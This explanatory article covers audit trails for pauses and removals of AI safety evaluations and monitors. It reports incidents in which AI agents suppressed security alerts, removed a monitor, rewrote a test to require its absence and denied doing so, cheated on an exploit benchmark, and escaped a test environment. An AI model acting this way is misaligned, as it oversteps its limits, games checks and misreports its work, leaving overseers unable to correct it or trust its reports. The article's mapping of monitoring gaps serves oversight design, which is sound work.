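# Audit Trails for Changes to AI Safety Evaluations and Monitoring

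## What an audit trail of oversight changes is

An audit trail of oversight changes is a protected, time-ordered set of records showing when an AI developer paused, weakened, removed or restored a safety check, who did so, why, and who approved it. It is meant for people who were not there at the time, such as someone reviewing an incident that involved an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools, such as by editing files or sending email). That reviewer might ask whether anything was monitoring the agent on the night of 6 March and, if not, who decided that.

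A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Monitoring means watching an AI system while it runs, by software or by people, to catch harmful or unauthorised actions. An activity log automatically records what the system did, including its inputs and outputs, tool calls and written reasoning. An oversight change is any act or failure that pauses, weakens, removes or restores an evaluation, a monitor or a log. Examples include a full disk that stops a log and an engineer's decision to raise a monitor's alarm threshold. A change record documents one such change, with its reason, approver and duration. The audit trail consists of the change records and the evidence linked to them.

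### Why the activity log cannot answer the question

Suppose the agent works overnight on a company's code, and its activity log has no entries between 01:58 and 04:03. The agent may have had no work, or the disk may have filled up. An engineer may have stopped the log to move it to new storage with a manager's consent, or to hide something. The agent may also have stopped it. The gap looks the same in every case, and reading the remaining entries more closely won't help because the log doesn't record why the entries stopped.

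A change record could show that engineer A stopped the log at 01:58 for a storage migration, that manager B approved this until 04:00, and that the agent could only read files in the meantime. The reviewer would then know that there was a coverage gap (a period in which required monitoring or logging did not run), whom to ask about it, and that it lasted three minutes longer than approved. The reviewer still would not know what the agent did in those two hours.

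Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Auditable Agents* when defining how much of an agent's run a record covers. Their measure counts the phases that left a trace, and they concede that it cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened unrecorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and treat the matter as an open problem. For monitoring, a change record at the stop and another at the restart would serve as such markers.

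*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates what a reviewer can conclude when a log is missing. In its example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the firm's agent sends it. No approval can be found for one email, but the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The paper's verdict is "undecidable" because someone may have approved the email even though no record survives, so reporting a violation would be an error. The lost log becomes a separate finding about record-keeping.

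Configuration files do not settle the question either. They can show what an agent was able to do, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but only a record of the run shows what it did. By the same reasoning, a settings file with the monitor switched on shows only that somebody meant the monitor to run.

A skipped evaluation is harder to detect than a stopped log. A stopped log leaves a gap in a series of entries, but a skipped evaluation leaves only a missing result, which nobody will notice unless a schedule or policy shows that it was due.

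### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes mainly from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles included compromise recording, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) paraphrases as saying that systems unable to prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense included auditing in its criteria for trusted computer systems. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1987) explains that these criteria require records detailed enough to trace an event to the individual who acted or on whose behalf a program acted.

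Some of the vocabulary comes from bookkeeping. *Security Audit Trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, takes its first definition from the same defence standard and describes tracing original transactions forward to records and reports, and reports back to transactions. The idea has been applied to AI only recently. Zhao and colleagues credit Brundage and co-authors with proposing audit trails in 2020 as one way to make claims about AI development verifiable. In the same year, Raji and colleagues published a framework for internal audits of AI systems. None of these precedents and proposals requires an AI developer to record a change to its oversight.

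### Recording that the recorder has stopped

Once a log is switched off, it cannot record that it was switched off. This self-reference problem sets oversight changes apart from most other events an organisation might want to record. Either the log writes an entry just before it stops, or something else has to write it.

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, an international catalogue of security requirements for computer products, lists the start-up and shutdown of the audit functions first among the events that a product must be able to record. It also recommends recording whenever someone enables or disables the tools that search audit data for signs of attack. Disabling those tools is close to switching off an AI monitor. These requirements apply to products whose security specification includes them. A reviewer who finds a start-up entry with no shutdown entry before it knows that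 the recorder crashed, lost power or was stopped by someone who killed the process, but can't tell from the entries which of these happened.

The 1987 American guide requires the mechanism that turns auditing on and off to be inside the system's protected core, where unauthorised users cannot reach it. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, advises drug makers and laboratories in its *GXP Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) that users should not be able to switch the audit trail off, and that if a system administrator does so, the organisation should keep a record of it. A stricter Indian rule on company accounts, reproduced in ICAI's *Manner of Books of Account to be Kept in Electronic Mode*, restricts companies, for financial years from April 2023, to accounting software whose audit trail nobody can disable.

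All of these are precedents for AI developers, but the Indian rule is a poor fit for monitors. A ledger can run for years with the same functions, whereas a monitor needs updates, raises false alarms and sometimes has to be taken offline for repair. A developer could still apply the rule to the audit trail itself, since there is much less reason to turn that off.

The British rule fits better, but it does not specify where the record of the administrator's action should be kept. An administrator who controls the trail can leave the action out. A second recorder helps, but it can also be turned off, which raises the same problem again. This regress ends, as far as anyone can end it, only with a recorder outside the control of the people whose changes it records.

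Current agent software mostly lacks such a recorder. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no edits) written by the framework itself. A language model read the source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The survey covered activity logs, but change records kept in the same software would have the same weakness.

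### Complete, made at the time, unaltered, true

A reviewer would like four things of an audit trail. It should be complete, with an entry for every oversight change. Each entry should be a contemporaneous record, made when somebody took the decision and not reconstructed later. Nobody should have altered it since. And what it states should be true. The MHRA guidance likewise lists "contemporaneous", "original", "accurate" and "complete" as separate requirements, and the separation matters because a trail can have any one of these properties without the others:

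- A complete set of entries may date from the week after an incident, when staff wrote them from memory.
- An entry made on the spot may give a false reason, such as a storage migration that never took place.
- An entry that nobody has touched since may have been false from the start.
- A trail in which every statement is true may still omit the one change that mattered.

People most often confuse "unaltered" with the other properties, probably because it is the one that software can check. The usual tool is a hash chain, a sequence of entries in which each carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues tested how much this guarantees by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record, then making aider keep a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted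 a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was designed to, because nobody had changed an entry after aider wrote it.

The same researchers also found records that were accurate but incomplete, even though nothing had interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, or a call with an argument the program didn't accept, the program rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set. Each of those records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the program.

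Careful reading may not have been enough to spot the omissions. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether particular aider records were faithful. Of the 14 records with a missing reply, one model called 7 unfaithful and the other called 8. But both also rejected honest records (5 of 13 for one model, 11 of 14 for the other), so neither could tell an omission from an honest account. The samples are small, but one would expect this result because an omission leaves nothing in the record to notice.

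Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this point. The proof assumes that the party under audit writes its own records and may omit events but never invents them. It compares a month in which every action complied with policy with a second month that is identical except for one extra action, which broke the policy and went unrecorded. The party's records for the two months are the same, including the signatures, so any rule that uses only those records must give both months the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, which leaves "undecidable". More signatures or fingerprints would not change this, because they protect only what the party recorded.

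Zhao and colleagues write about the actions of agents, but their argument applies equally to oversight changes. If a developer claims that it approved every pause in monitoring, its own change records alone cannot support the claim, however well it protects them. Support requires records from an independent writer that would have shown any pause missing from the developer's records. One authenticated pause is enough to refute the claim if a complete log of approvals contains none for it. Financial auditors use a related distinction, which Zhao and colleagues borrow, between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event that happened is recorded).

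### System cards and experiment trackers

AI developers already produce a good deal of documentation. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that none of it would serve as an audit trail, for reasons that differ by type of document.

A system card is a document that describes an AI system's abilities, test results and limitations, usually at release. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents curated and static because staff often compile them by hand from internal notes, and because they summarise the situation at a single point in time. A card may accurately report that a monitor covered every agent session on release day, but it can't show whether the monitor did so on a given night three months later.

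Experiment trackers, the tools developers use to log training runs, have the opposite strength. They record settings, datasets, code versions and scores in fine detail as the work goes on, so that developers can reproduce a result. They often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. A tracker might therefore show that an evaluation suite shrank from forty tests to thirty-one between two versions, but not whether anyone agreed to drop the nine.

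Ojewale and colleagues propose recording both kinds of information in one tamper-evident sequence, where a reader can detect alterations or deletions even if nothing prevents them. Approvals and waivers (recorded permissions to depart from a required safeguard, limited in scope and time) get their own entries next to the technical events they concern. In one of their scenarios, a bank deploys a chatbot and months later has to investigate a customer's complaint about unsuitable mortgage advice. The bank needs to know which model version was live, whether engineers had applied emergency fixes, and who authorised them. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across trackers, configuration files and email threads.

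Their trail covers a model's whole life, from training data to incident response, so a trail of oversight changes would be a small part of it. They support the design with invented scenarios and a small open-source program, and nobody has yet reported using it in a real investigation. They write that checking the hash chain establishes that the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". The check can therefore show whether the log was altered, but not whether every event reached it. They also say that a trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. If a waiver for a monitor took effect on Monday and an agent deleted a database on Tuesday, the trail would show that order, but somebody would still have to work out whether the monitor would have caught the deletion.

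## How evaluations and monitoring come to be paused, weakened or removed

Some oversight changes are decisions, and others happen without anybody deciding anything. The difference affects who is in a position to write the change record. An engineer who takes a monitor down for an upgrade can write the record beforehand, but when a monitor fails without an error message, nobody knows that there is anything to write. The examples in this table are invented:

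| Kind of change | Example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | An engineer stops a log for two hours to move it to new storage | The engineer, before the work starts |
| Emergency | Staff disconnect a compromised server, and the monitor on it stops too | The responders, at the time or soon after |
| Trade-off for speed or cost | A manager has the monitor read one session in ten to save computing power | The manager, when making the decision |
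| Silent fault | A monitor keeps running but rates serious cases as minor | Whoever discovers the fault, perhaps weeks later |
| Side effect of another change | A team moves an application to an interface that the monitor does not cover | The team, but only if it knows about the monitor |
| Act by an AI agent | An agent removes a monitor while rewriting a program | Software outside the agent's control |

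Evaluations can be paused, weakened or removed. An audit trail also has to show what happened to the test itself, since a developer may drop it, shorten it, change its grader or pass mark, or run it with safeguards reduced. One incident can involve several of these changes, as OpenAI's testing in the summer of 2026 did.

### Evaluations run with safeguards reduced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says in its technical report that it disabled certain safeguards for these tests so that the results would reflect a model's true capabilities. That is a good reason for disabling some of those safeguards. For example, a classifier that blocks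 hacking requests would hide a model's ability to hack.

The need to measure a model's full ability is a weaker reason for leaving out some safeguards than others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test environment lacked the safety classifiers and system prompts that customers' versions have. It also lacked auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's actions, and chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The need to measure full ability doesn't explain their absence, because a monitor that only reads and raises alerts doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do.

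OpenAI says that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal evaluations, but that statement doesn't explain why. One possible reason is the computing power required. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critic's commentary, reports that OpenAI describes the computing power its broader monitoring now uses as substantial. But OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason for leaving these evaluations out. A waiver that gave a separate reason for each safeguard would have raised the question of why each one was not applied, which a general entry such as "safeguards reduced for capability testing" would have hidden.

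The missing monitor mattered because staff could not have read the agents' output as it appeared. OpenAI's later review covered millions of training and evaluation runs and relied on automated monitors. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its monitor better at catching this sort of behaviour.

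People noticed parts of what was happening. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. By 5 July the agents had overloaded an internal server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

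When OpenAI rebuilt the server as an emergency repair, it also wiped the message board, which was evidence of what the agents had been doing. The preserved storage presumably kept a copy, but a team in more of a hurry could have destroyed it without knowing it existed.

OpenAI has published far more about this incident than companies usually do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report from the company and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. However, OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that began on the day the evaluations resumed and left out the observations in May and the advice of 27 June.

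Change records would help with those earlier decisions by identifying who approved the restart, on what conditions, and whether that person knew what the internal team had seen in May. They would also show who decided that these evaluations needed no reasoning monitor, or that nobody had considered one. The advice of 27 June left everything as it was, so strictly speaking there was no oversight change to record. A reviewer would still want it in the trail as evidence of what staff knew when they restarted the tests.

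OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

### Dropping, shortening and regrading a test

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and removed it from its index of evaluations, citing the investigation's preliminary findings. It would be hard to argue that the company should have kept the test running. But OpenAI uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it lost one of its measures of hacking ability just after that ability had proved greater than expected. The date and reason are public. A change record would also include the conditions for bringing the test back, any test that replaced it in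 the meantime, and the models OpenAI assessed without it.

ExploitGym also shows how a developer could shorten a test for a good reason and still mislead a later reader. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, apparently because agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get the answer. The dataset's creators had themselves suggested that some tasks might be impossible, so deleting the 198 would be reasonable. But a model that solves 350 tasks would score 39% on the full test and 50% on the remaining 700, and a reader who didn't know about the deletion could mistake the higher score for progress. The deletion could also hide real progress, because a more capable model might solve some of the deleted tasks.

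OpenAI's internal grader for ExploitGym also differed from the public one. The public grader checks that the agent found a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and that it did so through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI discloses that its internal grader did not check the second condition. Most of the agents in the incident already had the right flag through cheating, so this grader would apparently have credited them with an ability they had not shown. The difference became public only because OpenAI was explaining why the agents kept going after they had the flag. They had read about the public grader and believed that the flag alone would not be enough. A change record would show when and why the two versions diverged, which anyone comparing OpenAI's scores with another developer's would need to know.

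Changes to a pass mark are harder to see when the pass mark is a judgement. Google added three risk assessments to its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a model released in October 2026, and it calls two of them holistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes holistic assessment as running a variety of tests and then deciding how the result looks. Google said it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and handling the risks responsibly requires more transparency. Mowshowitz replies that this approach works at a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" at one that only wants to appear safe, though the large developers' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far. Mowshowitz also complains that the report switches between two older Gemini models for its comparisons, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

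Google was adding assessments rather than weakening its tests, but Mowshowitz's objection points to a difficulty for reviewers. They can spot a lowered numerical pass mark by comparing two documents. When the standard is an overall judgement, they can tell whether it changed only if the evaluators recorded, before seeing the results, what they would accept and which model they would compare against.

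Developers sometimes publish a partial record of such revisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and has a change log with two entries dated 9 September. In the first, OpenAI says it clarified how its alignment evaluations work, including which of them it built after training, and expanded on their limitations. It adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. The second lists "naming and substance updates" to a section on how the model reasons about being graded and overseen. This log offers more than the static documents described earlier usually do, but it only covers changes to the text. A change record for the evaluation itself would show whether the test had changed along with its description, who had approved the change, and whether the scores published on 3 September were still valid.

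### Faults and side effects

A monitor can become weaker while it keeps running. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an incident of 20 September 2026 in which an agent in a training environment got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. When OpenAI searched for similar cases, it found some that the monitor had rated as less serious than it should have. In certain cases, the agent's failure to find the information it wanted had been treated as evidence that it had not got past the restrictions.

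A log of when the monitor was running would show no coverage gap here. The most anyone could record is the date OpenAI discovered the fault and an estimate of how long the ratings had been wrong. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. In August it had said that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Mediafax doesn't report how the company had classified this alert, so it is unclear whether the delay broke the rule. A record made at the time could answer that question.

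Changes that weaken monitoring as a side effect are hard to record because the person making them is thinking about something else. OpenAI says in its technical report that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from people who don't realise that a change affects security. The same could easily happen with monitoring. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's documentation for outside developers, coverage depends on which programming interface an application uses to reach the model. The system monitors requests through the newer Responses interface, though it can automatically stop a conversation only if the request preserves context in certain ways. It does not monitor requests through the Chat Completions interface. A programmer who moved an application from Responses to Chat Completions, perhaps for compatibility, would therefore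 remove it from this monitoring without changing any monitoring settings.

A change in how a developer trains a model can also weaken a monitor. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz calls the danger obvious, since training directly on the reasoning may destroy its usefulness. If training penalised a model for writing about a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and this would look like better behaviour to anyone monitoring the reasoning.

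An engineer who adjusts a training penalty would probably not think of it as a change to monitoring, because nobody has touched a monitor. A developer that wants such changes in its audit trail has to decide in advance which training changes count as oversight changes. The record could then show when the penalty started and ended, and name any later models built on the affected one.

People can also disagree about why monitoring has weakened. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes little or none of this to recurrent depth, a new technique in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts this, but its doubt is a commentator's suspicion and isn't based on separate measurements. Both sides would have better evidence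 if the audit trail included measurements of how easy the model was to monitor before and after each major design change.

### Changes made by AI agents

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened monitoring of AI systems while doing ordinary engineering work. Neither had been told to do so, and each treated something else as permission.

In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while searching. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio*, an Italian report, the work stalled because the agent lacked access rights to a database it had to save to, and the researcher asked it to send the monitoring results somewhere else. Saving them would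 have triggered an alert to the security team. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent first concluded that the ban on messages did not apply to automatic safety alerts, and a subagent (a second agent working under it) agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, which it did. Afterwards the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

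The researcher had approved one oversight change, a new destination for the results, but the agent made a larger one. A trail that recorded only "monitoring output changed at the researcher's request" would describe the approved change accurately but omit the larger one. The monitor kept recording its findings throughout, so a reviewer who checked whether it was running would have found nothing wrong.

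In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to adapt a program to match a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then read the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so the program's checks would fail if somebody restored the monitor. The agent reported the job as finished and, when the user asked directly, denied having removed the monitor.

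The date of this change is uncertain. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says it happened on 6 October, but The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story, says it was discovered that day. If the second account is right, the press accounts do not establish when the monitor disappeared. A change record would show when the coverage gap began and ended, and would link to the instruction the agent relied on and to the person who wrote it. It would also show who restored the alerts and the monitor, and whether anyone reviewed the findings that no one had received.

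OpenAI also reported several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. The agent itself was still monitored, but records of its sessions could not show what the new software did. Help Net Security does not give the exact number of cases or describe the software's activity.

OpenAI gave neither October incident its top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic system stopped either run. The company has since specifically instructed auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this standard. Mowshowitz had criticised this general approach earlier in the year in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a reply to OpenAI's account of a different misbehaving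 model. Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as a second line of defence but argues that a developer who keeps patching individual failures without fixing the underlying tendency will face a much larger failure later. An audit trail that grouped similar changes over several months would show whether the patches were working.

OpenAI says it does not have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. They may have pressed on with the task without understanding why monitoring matters, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring in particular. OpenAI plans to investigate by running paired evaluations, rerunning agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examining the models' internal activity. Asking the agents would not settle the question, since one of them had already given a false account of what it did.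 Change records could show how often agents remove monitors, but they would not be enough on their own, because investigators would also need to know how often agents remove other components that seem to be in the way.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides some evidence on how common such behaviour is outside OpenAI. It examined 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from its researchers' own use of coding agents. An AI model judged each session against a written rubric, which the researchers had refined by checking samples by hand and having a second model challenge the most serious findings. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the first model found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into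 use.

Most of the examples concern tests and code review, so 1.9% is not an estimate of how often agents disable safety monitors. Some are still relevant to an audit trail, particularly those in which an agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. If a developer lets agents fill in its change records, such a claim would be recorded as an approval. At a rate of 1.9%, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would have about 190 severe cases daily, too many for staff to write up by hand.

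## What each record should contain

If a log shows only that a monitor stopped at 09:00 and restarted at 15:00, a reviewer can tell how long the coverage gap lasted but not whether anyone had the right to create it. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about an event only if it identifies the kind of event and the relation on which the answer depends. To establish that somebody had authority to act, the record has to show that the authority existed at that moment, covered this act, and had not been revoked. A log of actions and times doesn't show this. Janssen presents the criterion as a minimum, since a record that meets it can still be false or incomplete.

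### An invented six-hour pause

The following example is invented. A company uses 500 AI agents internally to write and test code. A monitor reads their tool calls and written reasoning, and alerts the security team if an agent seems to be exceeding its instructions. On 14 April 2026 the company pauses the monitor for six hours to upgrade its software. A full change record might look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry in the invented record |
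|---|---|---|
| Control and version | Which safeguard changed? | Agent monitor, version 4.2 |
| Previous and new state | What did the change do to it? | Read all sessions before the pause and none during it; version 4.3 reads all sessions afterwards |
| Models and users in scope | What lost coverage? | 500 internal coding agents, all running the same model, and the 120 engineers who use them; no customers' agents |
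| Start | When did coverage stop? | 14 April, 09:00 |
| Planned and actual end | Did the pause last longer than intended? | Planned 15:00, actual 15:00 |
| Requested by | Who wanted the change? | Engineer A, monitoring team, on 10 April |
| Approved by | Who allowed it, and with what authority? | Security manager B, on 13 April; B may approve pauses of up to eight hours, and read the request and the upgrade's test results |
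| Executed by | Who or what made the change? | Deployment program, started by engineer C |
| Reason | Why was it necessary? | Version 4.2 cannot read a new type of tool call and misses some file deletions |
| Alternatives rejected | Was there a safer way? | Running both versions at once needs more computing power than is available; stopping the agents would delay an urgent security fix |
| Expected risk | What could go wrong meanwhile? | An agent could delete or copy files without raising an alert |
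| Compensating measures | What replaced the safeguard? | Agents have no internet access; one of two named reviewers must approve each change to production systems before it takes effect; version 4.3 will read the saved activity logs by noon on 15 April |
| Dissent | Did anyone object? | Engineer D wanted the agents stopped because nobody would be checking changes to test systems; B disagreed because those systems hold no customer data |
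| Linked evidence | Where can a reviewer check this? | Request, test results, monitor and network settings before and during the pause, and the agents' activity logs, which are exempt from routine deletion |
| Proof of restoration | Is the safeguard working again? | At 15:00 engineer E confirmed that version 4.3 was receiving data from all 500 agents and that a planted violation had alerted the security team; it also caught all 40 stored violations that version 4.2 had caught |

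The same record would be accurate but useless if it said only "14 April, agent monitor: maintenance, approved". Suppose the company discovers in June that one of the agents deleted a research archive at 11:20 on 14 April. The short record doesn't show whether the monitor was off at the time, whether it normally covered that agent, who approved the pause, or whether anyone had considered deletions. It also doesn't show whether another safeguard should have prevented the deletion, or whether the monitor was ever turned back on.

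With the full record, the reviewer would know where to start. If the archive was on a production system, either a named reviewer approved the deletion or the compensating measure failed. If it was on a test system, the deletion was the risk that D had raised. Either way, version 4.3 should have found the deletion in the saved logs by noon the next day, so the reviewer would ask what happened to that check.

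### Approval, execution and restoration

The record has separate fields for the requester, the approver and the executor because a person or program may do something other than what the approver approved. In one of the October cases at OpenAI, a researcher approved a new destination for monitoring results, and an agent went further and had the alerts suppressed. A single field for the person responsible would have attached the researcher's name to both acts.

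*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental record format that takes this separation further. The format uses separate records for a decision, the delivery of the resulting instruction, its execution and the observed effect, because none of these proves that the next occurred. Software can then compare a digital fingerprint of the authorised action with one of the action the executor reports. A match shows that the two records agree, though the executor's report could still be false.

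In the invented example, the planted violation is better evidence than B's approval or the message that the upgrade succeeded, because it tests the whole route from an agent's action to the security team. The approval doesn't prove that the program stopped the monitor, and the message doesn't prove that version 4.3 is reading anything. Abak's format also records whether the person or system that observed an effect was independent of the one that executed the action, which is why E does the check here instead of C.

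Restoration is harder to define after an upgrade than after a restart. The company doesn't want version 4.2 back, so finding the old settings in place would suggest a problem. The reviewer can compare the two versions on the 40 stored violations, but version 4.3 could still be worse at catching other violations.

For each approval, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents together, would record the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, its time and any modifications. People rarely think to record the information presented, but if the decision turns out to be wrong, it matters whether the approver read a warning and dismissed it or never received it.

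Records should also describe compensating measures more precisely than they usually do. One of Janssen's examples is whether a human could intervene, which depends on whether that person had the authority and enough time to use it. "Human review" could describe someone who can block a change or someone who reads about it an hour later, and only the first could have saved the archive.

A blank dissent field could mean that nobody objected or that nobody asked. An entry such as "none; A, C and D consulted" avoids this ambiguity. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors check whether any deployment went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissenting views, and the same check would work for pauses in monitoring. Naming the objector may discourage people from objecting. A company could record only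 the objector's role, but a later reviewer would then find it harder to ask what the objector meant.

Links to evidence are of little use if the evidence has been deleted. Gomez and colleagues describe a sample audit finding in which a company's routine deletion removed key conversation data before investigators reached it. The recommended remedy includes keeping data from flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. The invented record exempts the logs from deletion for the same reason. These logs matter more than usual because no monitor read them as they were written.

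### The schema of Ojewale and colleagues

The closest published design for AI is the schema that Ojewale and colleagues propose for their audit trail. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A "details" field holds any other information about the event. Two further fields contain the fingerprints that make up the hash chain, and a signature is optional.

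Software records most of the events. During development, these include the start of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), evaluations, and saved checkpoints (stored copies of the model). During deployment, software records the start and completion of a rollout, changes in which users it reaches, and changes to the serving configuration, such as prompt templates or tool access. Once the model is in use, software records requests and responses, guardrail activations, drift in the model's behaviour, and incidents that staff open or resolve.

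People write three other types of event:

- An Approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset, the deployment of a model version or a wider rollout.
- A RiskWaiver records a waiver of a standard control.
- An Attestation is a statement that something is the case, for example that an evaluation is complete or that a dataset's licence allows its use.

Each of the three contains the decision's owner, the rationale or statement, the models or deployments it applies to, any constraints, and references to supporting documents such as tickets and risk assessments. In the accompanying program, a person enters these through a command-line tool that prompts for each field. An organisation can change which fields are mandatory by editing a configuration file.

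The six-hour pause would fit this schema awkwardly. B's decision would be a RiskWaiver with a six-hour limit. The stop and the restart would probably be two ServingConfigChanged events, because the schema has no event for pausing or restoring a monitor. Its monitoring events cover what a monitor or guardrail found, but not whether it was running. Ojewale and colleagues write that a trail should record the "logging posture" of a deployed system, roughly what the organisation logs and how, but they don't include an event type for changes to it.

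The schema also has no identifier for the monitor. To find every pause of the agent monitor in the past year, a reviewer would have to search the configuration changes for each deployment and separate the pauses from prompt edits. The core has one field for the actor, and a decision event adds an owner, but there is no separate field for the requester. Nor are there dedicated fields for rejected alternatives, compensating measures, dissent or proof of restoration.

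The program leaves "details" free-form, so if all of these went there, one team might write "monitor off" and another "oversight suspended for upgrade", and a search for either phrase would miss the other. Ojewale and colleagues provide a better solution called profiles, which add to the core for a particular sector or level of risk. Their example is a high-risk profile that requires an Approval before any deployment is complete. A developer could write a profile for oversight changes with two new events, one for a pause and one for a restoration, linked by a shared identifier. A pause without a matching restoration would then be easy to find.

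### The chemical-plant rule on management of change

American chemical plants have worked with a similar requirement since 1992. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), comes from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and applies to employers whose processes involve highly hazardous chemicals. It does not bind AI developers. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and these must ensure that somebody addresses five matters "prior to any change":

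- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorisation requirements

The reason, expected risk, planned end and approver in the invented record correspond to four of these. The wording is looser than summaries of the rule suggest. The paragraph requires written procedures, but it does not prescribe a form for each change or list what one must contain. The fifth item concerns what authorisation a change needs, which is not quite the same as who gave it. The paragraph doesn't mention rejected alternatives or dissent.

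OSHA is more specific about inspections and tests of equipment, including alarms and monitoring devices. For each one, the employer must document the date, the name of the person who performed it, the serial number or other identifier of the equipment, a description of the inspection or test, and the result. These five items would be a good minimum for proof of restoration, and an entry that reads only "Monitor back online" would lack almost all of them.

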